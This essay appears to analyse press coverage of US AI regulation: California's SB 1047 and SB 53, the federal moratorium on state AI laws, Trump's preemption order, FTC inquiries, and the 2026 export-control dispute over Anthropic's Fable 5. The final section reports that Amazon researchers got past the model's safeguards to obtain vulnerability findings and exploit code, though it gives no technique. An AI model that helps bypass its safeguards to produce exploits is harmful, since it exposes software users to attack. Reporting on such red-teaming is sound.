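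Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024. The amendments removed a proposed state agency to oversee AI models, according to Fortune (2024). They also limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had happened. The bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, appointed by the governor and the legislature, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

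### From a draft to the governor's desk

The Verge's *All the news about SB 1047, California's bid to govern AI* (2024), a running page of its coverage, lists nine stories. David wrote the first two, Wes Davis wrote two and co-wrote the veto story with Emma Roth, and Kylie Robison and Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, each wrote two. Robertson and Feiner, of the policy desk, wrote none. By 2026, however, Feiner and Jess Weatherbed wrote many of the posts on The Verge's *Regulation* page.

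David covered Wiener's plan early, in September 2023, after Time magazine obtained a draft. At that point the draft proposed transparency standards for the largest models and security measures to keep them out of the hands of foreign states. In January 2024 she reported on two AI bills from another state senator, Steve Padilla. The running page then has nothing until August 21. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February and the state senate passed it in May, so the page doesn't cover the months when legislators were shaping the bill and an objection could most easily have changed it.

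The August 21 story covered OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had written to Wiener that the bill could slow progress and drive companies out of California. He wanted federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws", an argument the industry pressed in Washington a year later. Davis credited Bloomberg with reporting the letter first.

Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill. He agreed that Congress should ideally handle the problem but doubted that it would. He thought the threat to leave made little sense because, as he correctly noted, a company that moved to Texas would still have to comply if it did business in California. But Kwon's broader worry, that each state might write its own law, did not depend on any one provision.

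The legislature passed SB 1047 a week later, and Davis described the three duties accurately in his report. Robison's feature on September 11 was less precise about the bill's purpose. She began with phone scams and sexual deepfakes of celebrities, wrote that the need to regulate had "never been more critical", and presented SB 1047 as California's attempt to regulate. But the bill's main duties dealt with mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and would have done little about scams or deepfakes. Other California bills dealt with deepfakes.

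Robison was also skeptical of the bill's opponents. She wrote that they had "painted a nearly apocalyptic picture" of its effects on start-ups, open-source developers and academics, in a passage in RightsTech's *Will California flip the AI industry on its head?* (2024). Some of the companies' language supports her. LAist reported that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places for AI.

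### The letters to Newsom

Lovely's first story, *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), appeared on the same day as Robison's feature. He had obtained three previously unpublished letters urging Newsom to sign the bill. They came from SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, and two women's groups, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her. The Verge linked to the full letters.

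The letters were newsworthy because the bill had little to do with what these groups usually lobby for. They warned about catastrophic harm from unregulated AI. NOW wrote that California's standards "will change the world", and later highlighted that line when promoting the story by Lovely (2024), *One of California's most influential unions weighs in on AI safety bill*. The letters are good evidence of who was lobbying Newsom but weak evidence about the danger, since an actors' union has no special knowledge of it.

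On September 17, Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas that SAG-AFTRA had wanted for its own members. Robison reported that one restricts contracts that let a studio replace a performer with an AI copy. The performer must know how the studio will use the copy and have a lawyer or union representative involved.

A week later, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry, including Ava DuVernay, Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal, published an open letter supporting SB 1047. The Verge reported that they thanked Newsom for the replica laws but wrote that the safety bill was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". Lovely called the letter the first organized celebrity campaign for AI rules that went beyond the entertainment industry's own interests. He wrote that the bill's opponents included most of the AI industry, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's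 mayor, London Breed.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, had asked Newsom to veto the bill. The law professor Lawrence Lessig rebutted them in The Nation, according to Alvarado in Tech Policy Press. The fight therefore did not follow party lines, as The Verge's lists of supporters and opponents showed.

### The veto and the people quoted

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to large models even for the most basic tasks, regardless of whether the setting was risky or the data sensitive. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies and pointed to 17 other AI bills he had recently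 signed, according to Fortune (2024).

The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*, by Roth and Davis, summarized Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 as the burden on companies, California's lead in AI and the possibility that the bill was too broad. Newsom thought the bill covered too many uses but too few models. The summary leaves out the second objection, which appears further down the story in a quotation.

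Roth and Davis quote or paraphrase seven people or groups in the story. The table lists them in order of appearance, with the number of words quoted from each.

| Speaker | Position | How the story presents it | Words quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom | Against the bill | Five quotations from the veto message | 137 |
| Scott Wiener | For the bill | Three quotations from a post on X | 59 |
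| Jason Kwon, OpenAI | Against the bill | Paraphrase of his August letter | 0 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Qualified support | One quotation from a letter to Newsom | 19 |
| Chamber of Progress | Against the bill | A two-word quotation | 2 |
| Jenn Crider, Google | Welcomed the veto | A two-sentence statement | 55 |
| Jamie Radice, Meta | Against the bill | A three-sentence statement | 47 |

The bill's opponents got 241 quoted words and its supporters 78, about three to one. Most of the difference comes from Newsom, whose decision was the news. Without him the count is 104 to 78. Amodei's support was lukewarm. He had written that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but Anthropic still worried about overly broad enforcement.

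Some of the opponents are also connected. Roth and Davis said that the Chamber of Progress represents Google and Meta, then included separate statements from both companies. The trade group and two of its members therefore account for three of the seven entries, while the bill's co-sponsors have none. The story lists Elon Musk, several Hollywood figures and two unions as supporters, but it doesn't mention Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, who both backed the bill. Readers could conclude that no leading scientist was in favor.

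The second sentence of CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes first-in-nation AI safety bill* called the veto "a major blow" to efforts to rein in a fast-moving industry with little oversight. The third gave the supporters' view that the bill would have led the way for the rest of the country, and Newsom's objections came after that. The Verge, by contrast, quoted Newsom five times before turning to Wiener. Neither opening is neutral, because CBS News first presented the veto as a defeat for regulation and The Verge began with Newsom's reasons for it.

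Google's statement in The Verge refers to "the Governor's responsible AI initiative", which the story never explains. Newsom had announced that the state would work with outside experts on safeguards for powerful models. KQED reported that the experts included Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of image recognition, and that she had opposed SB 1047. These details would have helped readers judge what kind of rules the governor wanted instead of SB 1047.

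### Whether size is a good measure of danger

The best argument against SB 1047 was Newsom's point about size. A model's training cost is a poor guide to what people will do with it. The bill would have covered a very expensive model that only answers customers' questions, but not a cheap one trained on data about viruses. Opponents' other arguments were easier to answer. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* predicted that companies would leave the state and take their tax revenue with them, a threat Wiener had already answered.

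Supporters replied that the most dangerous new abilities would probably appear first in the largest models, and that a high cost threshold spared start-ups and universities. The Board of Frontier Models could also have updated the definition of a covered model as the technology changed. Wiener did not want to wait for clearer evidence. He told TechCrunch that people tend to respond to technology by waiting for harm and then "wringing our hands." Newsom agreed in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

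It would be hard to write a law that satisfied both parts of Newsom's objection. Covering small, specialized models would have brought in many of the start-ups and academics that the bill's critics wanted to protect, and limiting the law to high-risk uses would not by itself stop a developer from releasing a model that someone else could turn into a weapon. Still, Newsom had identified a real gap, because SB 1047 did not cover dangerous models that were cheap to build from scratch.

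Meta's complaint about open-source development, the release of models that anyone can download and change, was also more serious than the threats to leave. A developer can't recall a model once other people have copies. The final bill partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. But developers still had to guard against unsafe modifications, and a cautious company might well have responded by not releasing its largest models.

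### California's second attempt

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The bill drew on a report from the experts he had brought in, including Li. Hayden Field covered the signing for The Verge and described the law as a second version of the bill Newsom had rejected.

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers, as SB 1047 would have done, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It has no shutdown requirement and no general duty to prevent unsafe modifications.

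SB 53, like SB 1047, uses size to decide which companies it covers, although Newsom rejected SB 1047 partly because it singled out large models. The two differ mostly in what they require of those models' developers. SB 53's most extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The law took effect in January 2026, when the Trump administration was already trying to stop states from regulating AI at all.

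## Federal power, state laws and the FTC, 2025 to 2026

The campaign against state AI laws had started in Congress the previous spring. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill, which he called the "big, beautiful bill", by 215 votes to 214. It included a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems".

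### The ten-year moratorium

In June, Field (2025) explained in *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* how far that wording might reach. Kyle Morse of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, told her that it could cover consumer-protection and civil-rights laws. A health-care or housing company that used AI might call itself an AI company to escape the rules for its own industry.

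Field also checked a claim by some of the moratorium's supporters that there were about 1,000 state AI laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures told her that lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 measures in 2025 but had adopted or enacted just over 75. The lower count weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state rules but doesn't refute it, since a company operating nationwide could still have dozens of new laws to follow.

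Field's sources mostly opposed the moratorium. The article opens with "This is absurd", a quote from Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Field also quotes Morse, Senator Ed Markey and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, against the moratorium. She does quote a compliance specialist, Jutta Williams, who said that fragmented rules bring costs and confusion but no progress, and a Cohere spokesman who wanted a federal standard. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple did not respond, which explains some of the imbalance. But she quotes none of the Republicans behind the moratorium, although Senator Ted Cruz's committee had just rewritten it.

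Amodei opposed the moratorium but wanted a federal law requiring AI companies to publish how they test for catastrophic risks. He objected that the moratorium would block state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place.

Cruz's committee replaced the outright ban with a provision that would deny federal broadband money to states that regulated AI. Nguyen described in *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* how the next compromise failed. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and people's likenesses. After a day of attacks from the populist right, led by the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined a Democratic amendment to remove the moratorium.

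The Senate passed that amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis voting against removal. Even Cruz, who had spent the weekend negotiating a softer version, gave up on it. The count exaggerates how much opposition there was. Nguyen's account of the failed deal is a better guide to the politics because it shows that a few Republicans had decided the outcome before the vote.

### What the leaked draft told agencies to do

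The idea returned within weeks. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the White House told agencies to look for ways around "onerous" state rules. In November, House leaders considered adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill, and a draft executive order leaked on November 19.

Nguyen's *Here's the Trump executive order that would ban state AI laws* reported on a copy of the draft order that The Verge had obtained. The Information, Reuters and Semafor had already reported on the document, according to Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, which published the full text. Nguyen went further than most reporters in asking who would gain from the order.

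The draft gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force that would sue states over their AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list state laws that conflicted with Trump's policy. States on the list would lose part of their money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. Every federal agency would also check whether it could withhold other grants from those states. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, would consider a national disclosure standard to replace state ones, and the FTC would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state AI law.

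David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, appeared throughout the draft. In *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, Nguyen wrote that every official given a task would have to consult him, making him "the US's AI policy gatekeeper". The draft's text, posted online as *Rumored Trump EO*, doesn't quite support that. The FCC and FTC would have had to consult only Sacks, but the task force and the commerce secretary would also have had to consult three other White House officials. The instruction to review grants across the government didn't mention him. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) described his role more precisely, saying he was involved in most of the work.

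Nguyen also reported that the draft left out several bodies with expertise in technology, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The draft did not name these bodies, but it did list the president's science adviser, by title, as someone to consult. The adviser, Michael Kratsios, runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

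### Why an order cannot create a moratorium

In Regulator's *What the leaked AI executive order tells us*, Nguyen interviewed Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization. He said the order could not create a moratorium, because an executive order is not legislation. The order could tell the Justice Department to sue a state, but a court would have to agree before the state lost its law.

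Bullock expected the order to work mainly by discouraging states from passing laws. A state that needed broadband money might win it back in court, but only after a long wait. The newsletter's figure of $42.45 billion is the size of the whole program. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) puts the part at risk at more than $21 billion. Bullock added that more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion in federal grants that state and local governments receive each year is discretionary.

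Bullock thought the legal arguments for suing states looked weak. The draft suggested that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, a theory that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case about pork, that such a challenge generally fails unless a state deliberately favors its own businesses. Supporters of the theory usually concede that the AI laws don't do this, so they rely on a 1970 case about cantaloupes, which lets courts strike down a law whose burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Bullock doubted that a federal judge would use that test to overrule a legislature on the value of a safety law.

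The threat to funding was harder to assess. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make grants depend on help with immigration enforcement, and states could make similar arguments about AI. However, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), published after the signing, explained that the broadband law protects most of the government's funding decisions from ordinary legal challenge. California and New York could probably manage without the money, but smaller, rural and often Republican states would find that harder.

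Nguyen's article on Sacks called the draft "legally unenforceable" outside the White House. That went further than her expert, Bullock, who thought some parts would probably fail in court, others were plainly lawful, and nobody could yet predict what would happen to the grants.

### The order Trump signed

Trump was expected to sign the order on Friday, November 21, but did not. The headline on Nguyen's article about Sacks said that Sacks's attempt to kill state laws "blew up in his face", but the article itself said only that the White House had backed off "temporarily". In early December, after Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill, Nguyen wrote in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* that it was inevitable that Trump would sign some order on the subject. On December 11, as Sacks looked on, Trump signed an order very similar to the one expected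 in November.

The table compares the leaked text with the official version, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Subject | Leaked draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Laws criticized | California's SB 53 and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | Colorado's law only |
| Catastrophic risk | Called a "purely speculative suspicion" | Not mentioned |
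| Lawsuits | Against state AI laws in general | Against state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy |
| Review of discretionary grants | Agencies act without consulting Sacks | Agencies consult Sacks |
| Proposal for Congress | Sacks and the Office of Legislative Affairs write it | Sacks and Kratsios write it |
| Exceptions to that proposal | None | Child safety, data centers, states' own use of AI, and other topics to be decided |

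After criticism of his influence, Sacks gained a role in reviewing grants, though he now had to share responsibility for the legislative proposal with Kratsios. Dropping SB 53 may matter more, since Bullock thought it lowered the chance that the administration would target that law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

The Verge's *Trump signs AI executive order pushing to ban state laws* correctly said that the final order was largely the same as the draft, but it missed the removal of SB 53. It called the exceptions "notable, and vague" and correctly linked them to the order's recommendations. It didn't explain that the task force could still sue over a child-safety law, or that agencies could still withhold grants because of one.

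### "Power grab" and "ban"

The full headline of Nguyen's newsletter referred to "the Big Tech power grab". One of her sources, a technology adviser close to the White House, had told her, "I don't want to say it was a power grab," and preferred to call it a consolidation of Sacks's power.

The term "Big Tech" is also imprecise. Doug Calidas, an advocate for AI regulation, told Nguyen that experienced lobbyists at companies such as Google and Microsoft understood what was politically possible, while Sacks and fellow venture capitalist Marc Andreessen would not compromise. The draft's commerce argument resembles the proposal from Andreessen's firm, which is good evidence of industry influence, but more by investors than by the largest technology companies.

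The newsletter gave little space to the case for one national standard. The signed order argues that 50 sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups, that some states force AI companies to build in ideological bias, and that state laws can regulate business beyond their borders. The first argument is the strongest, and people outside the administration share it. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported broad preemption partly to get rid of his own state's law, which he had signed. Nguyen interviewed Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, but quoted him only on how much money it would take to pressure California.

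Trump made the argument less carefully when he said at the signing that AI companies needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). SB 53 doesn't require a company to get California's approval before it releases a model. The order asked for a proposal to Congress rather than creating a national standard, and in the meantime it directed agencies to work against the state laws. "Power grab" was a loaded term for a real problem, since the administration wanted to remove state rules before there was anything to replace them.

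In Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), Mike Masnick accused the New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and the Guardian of telling readers in headlines that Trump had blocked state AI laws, when only Congress could do so. He praised NPR for pointing out that Trump's order might not be legal. Masnick is not particularly fond of state AI laws and mostly agreed that a single federal solution would be better.

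He did not name The Verge, and its report of the signing passes his test. The headline uses the phrase "pushing to ban", and the second sentence says that the order can't by itself override state laws. The Verge's November report does worse. Its headline described an order that "would ban state AI laws", and its opening sentence said that the order would give the federal government "unilateral power" over AI regulation. The report didn't mention until most of the way through that states could easily challenge parts of the order in court.

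Masnick overstated his case, too. He correctly wrote that the Justice Department can't challenge a state law just because it goes against the order. But the order tells the department to argue that state laws violate the Constitution or conflict with federal rules, and the department can make those arguments even if they are weak.

### The FTC as investigator and as a weapon against state laws

The order required the FTC, a consumer-protection agency, to explain when a state law that makes companies alter an AI model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The obvious target was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock could find no earlier case of the FTC using its deception rule to override a state civil-rights or consumer law. He noted that Colorado prohibits only discrimination that is already unlawful, and that nothing in its law appears to require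 a false answer.

The FTC is better known for investigating companies. Its investigation of OpenAI, over the company's handling of personal data and ChatGPT's false statements about people, became public in July 2023. The agency used a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and helps it decide whether a company has broken the law. A demand is not an accusation, and many investigations end without a case.

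In September 2025 the agency used a different power, section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to issue orders to seven companies that offer chatbots: Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Section 6(b) allows wide-ranging studies that, in the FTC's words, "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose", but companies must still answer. The agency asked how they measure harm to children, make money from engagement, design characters and use what people tell their chatbots.

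Feiner's *FTC orders AI companies to hand over info about chatbots' impact* says in its second paragraph that the inquiry is part of a study "rather than an enforcement action". It adds that the companies had 45 days to respond and that the FTC could open an enforcement investigation later. The distinction matters to families suing chatbot companies because a study doesn't find that a product is dangerous, although the companies' answers could lead the agency to evidence. The story leaves out one of the FTC's more revealing questions, about how companies use or share personal information from conversations.

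In a June 1 exclusive, Feiner (2026) covered an FTC investigation that could lead to a lawsuit against Microsoft. The agency was examining whether the company competes unfairly in cloud computing and software, and had sent demands to at least half a dozen of its competitors. Bloomberg had described the demands in February, but Feiner obtained new details from an industry source who had reviewed them, and The Verge verified the document. Among other things, the agency asked how rivals compete with businesses that combine AI with other software. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told Feiner this could mean the agency saw AI as part of an illegal tying arrangement, in which a company makes customers take one product to get another.

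Feiner explained why the source was anonymous, said what The Verge had checked and warned that the investigation might not lead to a complaint. That makes the story easier to judge than most of Nguyen's reporting on the White House, in which anonymous sources often described other people's motives. The source's interests are less clear, because someone in the industry who has seen a letter to Microsoft's rivals may well work for one of them.

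### After Sacks

Sacks left his White House post in March 2026. The Verge's *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* connected his departure to the fight over state laws, which it said had alienated Republican governors and MAGA populists. Officially, he left because he had used up the 130 days he could serve as a special government employee, according to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, a less central official role. His unpopularity may have made it easier to let him go, but the legal limit would have applied even if he had been popular.

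States kept legislating. On June 5 Feiner reported that New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on new large data centers, which AI depends on. The bill covered sites with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts. It ordered a study of their use of power, water and land, and required developers to hold and pay for public hearings. Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to decide whether to sign the bill, which would make it the first statewide ban of its kind. Maine's governor had vetoed a longer ban in April because it didn't exempt a project already planned.

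Feiner's story gave the sponsors' reasons and quoted a Long Island business leader who wanted the state to judge each project separately. It didn't connect the bill to the fight over preemption, though Trump's December order had directed Sacks and Kratsios to leave data centers, among other topics, mostly to the states. The White House's proposal to Congress would therefore be less likely to override a New York ban on data center construction than a New York law on AI models.

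### The Fable 5 dispute

The administration's attitude toward regulation was also changing. On June 2 Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, so agencies could assess the models' hacking abilities. Feiner called the framework voluntary in her first sentence and noted that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, though her headline, which said Trump had signed an order "to review AI models before they're released", made the review sound compulsory. She linked the change of attitude partly to Mythos, the Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws.

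Ten days later, on June 12, the government put two Anthropic models under export controls without asking for anyone's cooperation. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explained that under US law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

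Field's story, *Inside the fight over Claude Mythos 5*, relied on sources who described what Anthropic and its allies did that weekend. These sources were probably close to the company, since they could describe its private lobbying. The summary on The Verge's *Policy* page says that the government "torpedoed" the model while the company and "other AI boosters" tried to explain that Fable 5 wasn't too powerful. "Torpedoed" favors Anthropic's view of events, although "boosters" is unflattering to its allies.

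The Verge also reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had given the government his company's findings about Fable 5 shortly before the decision. Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The researchers had made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

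Anthropic said that much weaker models could do the same, including, for the exploit, its own Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the Amazon report was poor evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, a point Anthropic's allies had made that weekend. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had much to gain from the result. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

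Patel discussed the dispute in a podcast episode that the *Policy* page introduced as Anthropic's "first taste" of the administration's new system for regulating AI. That description conflates the voluntary reviews of June 2 with the export controls, which rest on older powers and can take effect immediately. In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.
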